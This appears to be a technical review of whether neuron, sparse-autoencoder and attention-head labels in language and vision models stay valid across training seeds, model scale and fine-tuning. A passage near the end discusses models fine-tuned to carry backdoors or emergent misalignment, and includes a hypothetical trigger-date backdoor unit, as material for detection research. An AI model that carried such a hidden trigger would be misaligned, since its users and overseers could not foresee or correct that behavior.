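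Researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images and ran these through another model. They stretched the activation maps to the same size, then correlated every unit of one model with every unit of the other, across all layers. Two units counted as a match if each was among the other's five most correlated units. If a unit of the generator had a match in every other model, they called the whole set Rosetta neurons, after the stone that carries one text in three scripts.

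Grouping near-duplicates typically left around 50 shared concepts per dataset. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish, the head, hand and shirt of the person in the picture, and also contours and shading. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that the obvious label for a unit is right. In one image of a dog, matching units in two models were active where the tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible. Both units may have been responding to the surroundings in which tongues appear.

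### Matches without a threshold

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the rule. Two units match only if they are mutual nearest neighbors, meaning each is the other's closest match. This version sets no minimum correlation.

Suppose unit A1 of network A has its highest correlation, 0.35, with unit B7 of network B. If B7 has no higher correlation with any other unit in A, the two count as a match despite the weak correlation. Now suppose A also has five near-duplicate comma units, whose correlations with B's only comma unit range from 0.86 to 0.90. Only the one at 0.90 counts, because B's unit can have only one closest match. A1 would fail the criterion of Gurnee and colleagues, an excess correlation above 0.5, but all five comma units would meet it if the baseline were 0.2.

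Mutual matches can also arise by chance. In an n × n table of independent random numbers, each entry has a 1 in 2n − 1 chance of being the largest in both its row and its column, so the expected number of matches is n²/(2n − 1), or about half of n. Correlations between real units are far from independent, and chance produces many fewer matches than this, but a count of mutual matches still means little without a control.

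Dravid and colleagues found 3,156 mutual matches between two seeds of Pythia-160M, among 36,864 MLP units, or 8.6%. Only 1.26% of the model's units were universal by the excess-correlation criterion. The two studies also used different numbers of runs and different text, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of matching rule.

Comparing Pythia-160M with the smallest GPT-2 instead gave 2,672 matches, or 7.2%. That is only about 15% fewer than between Pythia seeds, even though GPT-2 belongs to another model family and was trained on different data. Most units with no match in GPT-2 would therefore have none in a reseeded Pythia either. Residual stream coordinates seem to have weaker counterparts across models. *SharedSAE* (2026) paired each coordinate with its best match in another model and reports a median correlation of only 0.14.

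### From 100 million to 30 billion parameters

Dravid and colleagues paired language models of roughly equal size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ran them on about 10 million tokens of text. The families divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that started and ended at token boundaries in both models. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with diffusion models and matched the units of these generators with those of image-recognition models, up to 5 billion parameters. *Rosetta Neurons* had reported failure with diffusion models, which usually build an image in many steps. The newer study used diffusion models that need only one step.

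In both domains, the number of matches R grew as a power of the number of units N:

R = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

When the exponent α is between 0 and 1, larger models have more recurring units, but these make up a smaller share of the total. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring units (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. It would fall to about 32% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units, a 50-fold increase that reduces the share to about a fifth at α = 0.6.

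The power laws fit closely, with R² around 0.99, but each curve rests on only three to six sets of models. Model families also differ in how much text their members have seen. The more convincing evidence comes from pairs of Pythia seeds, where data, training method and number of tokens were the same at every size:

| Pythia model | MLP units | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
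|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The fitted exponent after training is 0.68. Before training, matches are few and show no clear trend with size, so the larger number of candidates does not by itself explain why larger trained networks match more often.

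As a second control, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions of one trained model's activations, so that every unit kept its overall distribution but the two models' activations no longer lined up on the same text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without the usual trend. The matches therefore depend on shared responses to particular inputs. But neither control accounts for the coarse behavior that trained models share. Gurnee and colleagues' rotated baseline does, so some mutual matches might not pass their test.

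Near-duplicate units could also lower the share. If larger models have more of them, a one-to-one rule misses more recurring units as size increases. The researchers partly checked this by accepting pairs in which each unit was among the other's several closest matches. They found more pairs but similar exponents, so duplicates are probably not the main cause.

The exception was DINOv3, a family of vision models that showed no clear trend with size, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. DINOv3's training encourages intermediate representations to keep statistical properties they had earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are distributed among units. If so, the scaling law depends on training method as well as model size.

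### A model of limited capacity

To explain the exponents, the researchers propose that features compete for clean representation in a limited number of units. The model starts by ranking features by importance, meaning how much each helps the network reduce its loss. The feature of rank r has importance

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

If β is 5/3, for example, the eighth feature is 1/32 as important as the first.

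Each feature also has an isolation score, s, measured on the unit most devoted to that feature. The score is the variance in the unit's activation that comes from the feature, divided by the variance that comes from everything else. If commas account for three quarters of that unit's variance, their score is 3.

A network cannot isolate every feature, because the total variance of its activations is limited. The model therefore caps the sum of all scores at a fixed multiple of N. It sets the benefit of isolating a feature at w × log(1 + s), which has diminishing returns. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.69w, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10w.

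The best allocation makes a little extra isolation equally valuable for every feature that gets any. That requires w/(1 + s) to be the same for all of them, which leads to

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond

Here r₀ is the rank at which isolation ends. Summing the scores and setting the total equal to the cap shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β) in large networks.

If two networks isolate a feature with the same score s, and everything else in the two units is unrelated, the units' correlation is s/(1 + s), or 0.75 for a score of 3. In the model, a feature is detectable in both networks if s reaches a fixed threshold τ. The number of such features is r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), so it also grows as N^(1/β), or N^0.6 when β = 5/3.

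Suppose r₀ is 100 and τ is 3. About 44 features are detectable, and the feature of rank 50 just misses the threshold with a score of 2.2. With ten times as many units, r₀ rises to roughly 400, about 170 features are detectable, and the same feature scores about 30.

The model shows how a falling share could arise, but the exponent is a weak test of it, because any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of β and nobody has measured β independently. Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents by mutual matching. But they built the predicted scores and independent mixtures into the simulated units, so the simulation tests the matching rule, not whether real training works this way. The model also assumes superposition, with more features than units at every network size.

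### A growing gap in selectivity

In the capacity model, features that are already detectable become more isolated as the network grows, as feature 50 would after crossing the threshold. The remaining units represent a growing number of features without isolating any of them. The model therefore makes a further prediction that is easier to test, that recurring units should become more selective with size and the others should not. Dravid and colleagues call this pattern the Neuron Polarization Effect.

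In language models, researchers compared each unit's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, then computed the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is 0 for a bell curve and high if a few values stand out. Suppose a unit's similarities to 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, except that 20 tokens have a similarity of 0.5. Those 20 raise the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 24. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average excess kurtosis rose with model size for recurring units and stayed low for the rest.

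For vision models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that activated each unit most and judged whether a single visual feature explained them all. As models grew, the share of units that passed rose among recurring units and fell among the others. A unit's top images can give a misleading picture of what it responds to, but GPT-5.4 judged both groups the same way. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at picking out which of ten new images activated a unit, compared with 50% by chance.

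A smaller recurring share could raise the average selectivity of recurring units even if no unit changed. If selectivity followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 at every size, and matching picked out the most selective units, the top 10% would average 3.3 and the top 4% would average 4.2. But the average of the remaining units would also rise slightly, from 0.74 to 0.87, whereas in the vision models the remaining units became less coherent, according to GPT-5.4. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain the vision result. It could explain more of the language result, and comparing the same top percentage at every size would help show how much.

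Recurring units also seem to contribute more to a network's predictions than other units do. Zeroing the 2,672 units that Pythia-160M shares with GPT-2 impaired Pythia's predictions much more than zeroing the same number of other units in the same layers. Recurring units were more active on code and mathematics in larger models, which fits the idea that rarer features become detectable as networks grow.

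Dravid and colleagues tested whether labels held on new data by comparing a recurring unit with a non-recurring one from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B. A language model had labeled both as JavaScript units from their top examples. The researchers then used each unit to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the recurring unit scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. The non-recurring unit also responded to PHP and other web code. This is only one pair, but it suggests that recurrence might help researchers choose which labels to trust.

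### Can most units have one job if few of them recur?

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of unit poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but the share of units with a mutual match in another model is probably much smaller at that scale. That share is 7.2% in Pythia-160M. If the number of matched units grows as the total number of units to the power 0.6, the share would fall to about 1.5% in a model with 2 million units. This is a rough extrapolation, but if both estimates are even approximately right, the great majority of single-purpose units have no mutual match in another model.

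That is possible if networks divide the same subject differently. Suppose that two small networks each have one unit for cars and two large networks each have ten, a split like the one Cammarata saw in image classifiers. If one large network divides cars by type and the other by viewing angle, every unit is readable but few have a close counterpart in the other network. The recurring share would then fall with size even though no unit mixed unrelated things. The scaling law is therefore compatible with Cammarata's estimate.

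A unit with a low selectivity score may still have a single function. For example, the output weights of a unit that counts brackets may not favor any small group of tokens. Comparing output weights directly with token vectors also ignores what later layers do with the output. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used, takes those layers into account.

The capacity model treats the other units as mixtures of many features, none of which dominates, and this is harder to reconcile with the 90% estimate. If nearly all units in Qwen3-32B were such mixtures, 90% of poles could not have one main function. Dravid and colleagues give examples of randomly chosen non-recurring units in Pythia-6.9B that appear to respond to unrelated things, but they showed only the top five passages for each unit and caution that the sample is small. Cammarata studied a newer model and looked for less obvious connections,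 so neither set of observations refutes the other.

A direct test would use two independently trained models and sort the units of one by whether they have a match in the other. Researchers would describe each unit without knowing which group it belonged to, and others would test the descriptions on new text, as Tigges and colleagues did for a single model. If descriptions of unmatched units passed about as often as those of matched units, the capacity model would be wrong about the unmatched units. If the descriptions of unmatched units mostly failed, the 90% estimate could not hold for the tested model. The labeling study that inneratom-ai has announced would be more informative if it also recorded which units recur.

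Researchers could also try to reconstruct an unmatched unit's activation from units in the other model. If a few units for related kinds of car were enough to reconstruct a sports car unit, the two networks would have divided the same concept differently. If the reconstruction required dozens of units for unrelated things, that would favor the capacity model, especially if the sports car unit's description also failed on new images.

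## What happens to a unit's meaning when training continues?

Researchers usually label units in a language model just after pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. But Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most models in use have had further training since. A developer may continue the same run to a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), fine-tune the finished network, or replace it with one trained from scratch.

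In the first two cases, unit 412 is still the same unit, though it may no longer respond to commas. After retraining, researchers can only look for a unit that matches it.

### Units that stay universal

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed the MLP units of five GPT-2 small models, trained from different seeds, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training). The share of universal units, those with an excess correlation above 0.5, rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then to 5.71%, or from about 1,750 to about 2,100 of the model's 36,864 units. Most universal units had evidently formed by step 100,000, so the study can't show when they appeared.

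Over 80% of the universal units at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, compared with the fewer than 6% expected if universal status were random at each checkpoint. More than 90% stayed universal in the last two of the twelve layers, while turnover was highest in the middle layers. Some of this turnover may be trivial, because a small drop in excess correlation could disqualify many of the units. At 300,000 steps, only 2.41% of units had an excess correlation above 0.6, so more than half of the universal units were within 0.1 of the threshold.

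The researchers also set units to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the KL divergence, averaged over tokens:

KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability the intact model gives to x as the next token, and Q(x) is the probability after the change. Removing all the universal units changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others had little effect.

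Taken literally, this result means that GPT-2 small would work almost as well without 94% of its MLP units. That would be surprising, because even the smallest Gemma 3 model needs over a third of its units per token. Removing universal units from the first layer also did far more damage than removing them from any other layer, so much of the overall difference may come from that layer. The direction of the result is better supported than its size, because the direction matches Dravid and colleagues' ablations in Pythia-160M.

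A unit can stay universal after its label has become wrong. Suppose that a unit in each of two runs responds to commas at 100,000 steps, but by 300,000 steps both respond to the ends of clauses, with or without a comma. Their correlation may be as high as before, but the label "comma" no longer fits either unit. Conversely, if only the second run's unit changes, the first may stop being universal although its label is still correct. To check whether a label still fits, researchers would have to compare the unit's activations with its activations at an earlier checkpoint, which this study did not do.

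In the residual stream, training also makes coordinates agree between two Pythia runs slightly more than random mixtures of coordinates do. De Varda and colleagues tracked this advantage across 29 checkpoints. It started near zero, increased most after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps, and was still growing at the last checkpoint. Agreement can increase only if some coordinates change what they respond to, so labels from the first fifth of training would be risky to reuse. The researchers suggest that a coordinate may come to respond to the same inputs as the few MLP units that contribute most to it, but they have not tested this.

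### Different units for the same job

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) compared the same units of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The study covers 169 Python grammatical constructs, such as the keyword "for". For each construct, Wilam measured how much higher a unit's average activation was on the token in its grammatical role than on the same token in another role. The 7,373 MLP units with the largest differences, 5% of the total, were the construct's *carriers*. Two sets of prompts at the same checkpoint produced lists of carriers that overlapped by 84%, so differences of up to about 16% between checkpoints could be noise.

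The carriers did not settle at any point during training for any of the 169 constructs, although Wilam had predicted that they would. Even late in training, the share of carriers that dropped out within 20,000 to 30,000 steps exceeded the noise by 30 percentage points. Yet the model's performance had long been stable. For the 16 constructs whose grammar partly determines the next token, the model's error on such tokens had mostly stopped falling after 4% of training.

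Removing the units that were carriers at the time also did more damage as training continued. At 4 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 more than removing a random set of the same size. The difference was 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. But only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end, and removing that old set from the final model had an effect indistinguishable from that of removing random units. A list of important units can therefore go out of date without any change in what the model can do.

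A unit that dropped out of the set of carriers returned at a later checkpoint 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar units that were also outside the set, so the carriers did not change at random. Half of the absences lasted no more than 10,000 steps. Wilam interprets this to mean that a larger pool of units can fill this role, and that which of them are most active keeps changing.

Being a carrier is much less specific than having a label, which may partly explain why these results seem to conflict with the high persistence of universal units. Since 5% of units are carriers for each of 169 constructs, the average unit is a carrier for about eight of them. It could stop being a carrier for one construct while its main function stays the same. Universal units, by contrast, tend to be unusually selective. But low specificity can't be the whole explanation, because Wilam found similar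 instability when only the top 1% of units counted as carriers, so that the average unit was a carrier for fewer than two constructs. The study doesn't show how often a sharply tuned unit, like one for commas, changes its function.

The training schedule may also affect how quickly carriers change. OpenCoder's main run used a constant learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In a branch that gradually lowered the rate, carriers changed more slowly for all 169 constructs. However, the mix of training data changed at the same time, so the lower learning rate may not be the cause.

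Attention heads can also exchange roles. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several tasks through the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. In one task, two people go to a store, one of them gives a drink to someone, and the model should name the other person. One head in Pythia-160M began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head helped the model continue sequences such as days of the week, but lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

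The steps of the naming task also stayed the same. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. To test whether the model still worked this way, the researchers disrupted all the heads of the expected type at each step and calculated

share = effect of disrupting the expected heads / effect of disrupting everything that could affect this step

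If disrupting the expected heads reduces the model's preference for the correct name by 3, and disrupting everything relevant reduces it by 4, the expected heads account for 75% of the effect. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the prediction, with no dramatic changes once the mechanism had formed. Because it is measured for types of head, the share can stay constant while individual heads exchange roles. Of the four levels described at the start, the two checkpoints match at the algorithmic level but not at the implementation level.

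The evidence for stable algorithms comes from one simple task and one family of models, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. They also found that larger models generally used a more stable set of components, although the set used for one task, predicting "he" or "she", could change substantially even late in training.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seems to disturb units less than pretraining does. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured this in three families of models with experts. They scored the importance of each unit on texts from a given field, such as medicine or code:

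importance = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w_out‖

For each token, a is the unit's activation and p is the weight that the router gives to the unit's expert. The last factor is the length of the unit's output vector. The researchers ranked the units by importance and compared the rankings at neighboring checkpoints. The median rank correlation was between 0.842 and 0.939 during pretraining, and between 0.997 and 0.998 during post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. Part of this gap may reflect differences in how much training separated the checkpoints.

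A few units can change greatly in importance even when the rank correlation is 0.998. If one of 10,000 units went from least to most important and the others kept their order, the correlation would be 0.9994. Anyone who relies on a particular unit has to check that unit. Even if its importance stayed the same, it could have started responding to something else.

Similarity between whole layers is even less informative about single units. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. After 800 steps, the cosine similarity between the hidden activations before and after training was 0.997 in layer 7 and 0.966 in layer 22. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.966 still differ by about 26% of that length, and a few coordinates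 could account for most of the difference.

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, compared each MLP unit in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the same unit in Instruct, the version fine-tuned to be an assistant. For each unit, Davies passed the input weights w_in through the matrix that normally turns the model's final state into token scores, and recorded the highest-scoring token. The idea is that a unit that responds to dogs should have input weights similar to the model's vector for "dog". The top token was the same in both versions for 75.4% of the 458,752 units. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, unrelated weights would almost never have the same top token.

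The other 24.6%, or about 113,000 units, may have kept their labels. A change from "dog" to "puppy" counts as a different token, and a small change in the weights could reorder a unit's top tokens if none clearly ranked first. A unit's label could also change while its top token stays the same, because the method ignores w_gate, the other list of input weights in Llama's gated units.

A "dog" unit in layer 26 was among those that kept their top token. When Davies fixed its output at a high positive value, the base model nearly always completed "My favourite animal is" with "dog", and the Instruct model always talked about dogs when asked for its favorite animal. So the unit's effect on the output survived fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether the same texts still activate the unit, because Davies set its value by hand.

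Shone and Dunlap also compared each unit of a fine-tuned model with the same unit in its base version, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that units acquired in pretraining. Their test models had been fine-tuned to misbehave in known ways. Some had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to broadly harmful behavior, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. From these comparisons, they could find the units behind the trained behavior and develop ways to detect that behavior from the weights.

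If fine-tuning reuses old functions, labels from the base model can help explain what has changed. But a unit may perform its old function in new situations. Suppose a unit in the base model is active in quarrels and promotes insults. After someone trains a backdoor into the model, the unit might also be active whenever the prompt contains a certain date. A label that describes what the unit adds to the residual stream would still be correct, but one that describes when it is active would omit the date, which is the most important case.

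Other work suggests that fine-tuning mostly adapts what is already there. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* reports that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities, although the evidence comes from synthetic tasks. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to sort MLP units into broad classes before and after training on reasoning. The proportions were similar, with slightly more units specific to one subject afterward. Individual units could still have changed class, since moves in opposite directions would leave the proportions similar.

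### After retraining

Two networks with the same architecture can solve the same task with very different mechanisms if one was already trained on something else and the other starts from scratch. Lin, in *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, compared two GPT-2 models on a context-dependent decision task from neuroscience. One had been pretrained on text before learning the task, and the other learned the task from scratch. The pretrained model relied heavily on its existing representations, particularly in later layers, while the other developed mechanisms more specific to the task. This is a bigger difference than a new random seed, because only one of the models had learned from ordinary text.

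Retraining can also produce a unit with a function seen in an earlier network, as it did for the sentiment model, but researchers have to test the new network to find that unit.

### What to test again

Researchers can first check whether each labeled unit still behaves the same at a later checkpoint of the same run by running both checkpoints on the same text and correlating the unit's old and new activations. A low correlation means that the label needs a new test. A high correlation supports keeping the label only for that kind of text, and the unit's weak activations could still have changed. If the label included a claim that the model relies on the unit, researchers also have to repeat the ablation, because Wilam found that a model can come to rely on other units while its performance stays the same.

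Testing whether a unit has kept its meaning after fine-tuning requires a wider range of text. Suppose that after training on code, the comma unit's new activations on news articles have a correlation of 0.98 with its old ones, but it now responds to semicolons in code. A test on news articles alone would miss the change, so the test should also include examples like the fine-tuning data and prompts that might trigger any new behavior. Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) described each unit by how its activation is distributed over tokens, so that they could compare the same unit between stages of training. In this example, semicolons would make up a larger share of the comma unit's distribution after fine-tuning.

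Even if a unit's label still fits after further training, detection thresholds and steering values chosen for the old model may no longer work. A detector that counts the unit as active above 5 could raise more false alarms if fine-tuning doubled the unit's activations. A steering value that slightly changed the old model's output might change the new model's output much more.

Researchers have to establish every label again after retraining a network. They must first find a unit whose match to the old one clearly beats the rotated baseline, then test the old description on new text. If no unit matches, they cannot reuse the old label.

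## Do explanations built on something other than single units carry over better?

Single units may be the wrong parts to compare. If every training run learned the same concepts but divided them among its units differently, another way of dividing networks into parts might show what they share. Researchers have tried comparing learned dictionaries of features, whole subspaces, attention heads and algorithms.

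### Retraining the dictionary on a fixed network

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a few active features from a large dictionary. It takes a vector x of activations from one place in the network and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers label features much as they label units, but the label depends on both the autoencoder S and the network M. Researchers can therefore change the seed of S or the seed of M.

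Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% did.

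Many of the features that failed to recur were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Both SAEs were trained on the same network, so a label can fail to carry over even when the activations it describes are identical.

Larger dictionaries agreed less. Paulo and Belrose think of features as categories that a dictionary can subdivide, which suggests a reason. A small dictionary may have room only for a general feature such as legal text, while a large one can divide legal text by country, document type or grammatical role.

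The activation function matters too. Older SAEs use ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations, while TopK SAEs keep only the k highest activations for each token. Paulo and Belrose found that the older design agreed more across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured what this agreement costs. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a counterpart in the others. They required a similarity of 0.7 between decoder directions. A feature is *stable* if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and *unstable* if it recurs in at most 5%. Some of their results for different designs were:

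| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, explains as much variance as the last TopK design and has a third as many unstable features, but it uses more features per token. Longer training helped at first, but the unstable share of TopK features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

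At the other extreme, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched across seeds, using mutual nearest neighbors and the same 0.7 threshold. The matching rule probably explains little of the difference, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs. Dictionary size does not explain it either, since the SAEs in the pruning study had eight features per activation dimension, compared with 21 in the GPT-2 experiment. Shorter training is one possible cause. Because results vary this much, no single percentage describes how well SAE features recur.

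Some reports of high stability may be misleading because the SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began from the same random seed, which probably helped another team match features between layers. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) also attribute the stability of the archetypal SAE design to shared starting weights. They instead improved agreement between seeds by forcing the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which leaves training with fewer equally good solutions to choose from.

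### Which features to trust

Stable features, the ones that recur, seem to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable features from the reconstruction, then separately removed four times as many unstable ones, to make up for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features tended to concern spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable features more often concerned phrases or grammatical roles. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

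A good interpretability score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model could often describe these features about as accurately as features from the trained models. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which even a random network can pass along. Recurrence was a better test, since a much smaller share of features recurred when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2.

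A researcher who wants labels that still apply in a newly trained dictionary can therefore train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from such features, and after brief further training it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But some of its features became less reproducible during that training, so unstable directions evidently have some use.

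### The same subspace with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE lie mostly in a subspace that also fits the unstable features of another, so these features are not simply noise. The SAEs differ in how they divide this shared subspace into features.

Suppose part of the activations varies equally in all directions of a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active features. But each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbors in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

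The researchers produced the same effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature that one SAE found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring in another. They caution that unstable features in real models may not all arise this way.

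The same geometry explains how two whole layers can count as nearly identical when none of their units match. One common measure, representational similarity analysis, takes a set of inputs and computes the distance between the activation vectors of every pair. It then correlates the distances in one network with those in the other. Rotating a layer leaves the measure unchanged, because

‖Rx − Ry‖ = ‖x − y‖

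for any rotation R. Suppose network A has 512 uncorrelated units that vary equally, and network B's activations are A's after a random rotation. The similarity is then a perfect 1, but a typical unit of B has a correlation of only about 0.13 with its best match in A. Another family of measures, based on canonical correlation, also ignores stretching and other invertible mixing, and so is even less informative about single units. A high score on any of these measures is good evidence that two layers hold similar information, but a label for unit 412 needs unit 412's own direction.

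### Retraining the network too

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied such measures to the features of different models. They paired features that were active on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired features had similar geometric relations in both models. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the canonical correlation score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Distances between features were much less similar across the two models, with a score of 0.195.

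Before scoring, they removed features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. Their result therefore shows that a well-matched minority of features has a similar arrangement in both models. They also compared models of different sizes or versions, not copies that differ only in seed.

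McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did compare seeds, using nine Pythia-70M models. An SAE trained on one model failed on the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then ran one batch of text through two models at a time and looked for the rotation that best aligned their activations:

R = arg min ‖A₂R − A₁‖

Here A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' activations, with one row per token. After this rotation, the original SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the second model. McCann concludes that features are universal up to a rotation, and that this rotation looks like one drawn uniformly at random. McCann expresses confidence in the main result in a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, but asks readers to check the claim about uniform randomness most closely. The method is untested on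 models with over 10 billion parameters.

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the same features recur. In a small model that McCann trained to check brackets, an SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations, so it could apparently reconstruct vectors that didn't contain the features it had learned. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers a substantial part of what the models share, but many labels would still not carry over.

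Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between models. Before any alignment, SAEs trained separately on two models had very similar decoder directions in the middle layers, with an average best similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If a random rotation separated the models, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions should have a similarity of only about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same weights and many features stayed close to them.

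*SharedSAE* trains one dictionary on four language models from different families, so their features don't have to be matched afterwards. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. Half the time, the four models together determine which features are active, and half the time one model determines this for all four. Each model's feature activations must also help reconstruct the other models' activations. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs, and its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features matched between separately trained SAEs.

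Researchers can add another model to a shared set of features by training only a new encoder and decoder, then reuse the existing descriptions. This is the most practical way so far to carry labels to another network, but researchers still have to check that the old labels are accurate for the new model. Because training rewards agreement between the models, the result shows that they can use a common set of features, not that they would have developed it independently.

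### Attention heads that form on schedule

An attention head is a much larger component than a unit, and its role can be easier to define. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied 1-back heads, which direct attention from each token to the one just before it. A head's score is the average share of attention that goes there:

R = average of A(i, i − 1) over all tokens i after the first

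where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. If a head gives 60%, 80% and 70% of its attention to the previous token in a short text, its score is 0.7.

Trott followed nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, through 16 checkpoints. In all four sizes, the highest 1-back score in the network rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for different seeds of the same model and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The position of the strongest 1-back heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

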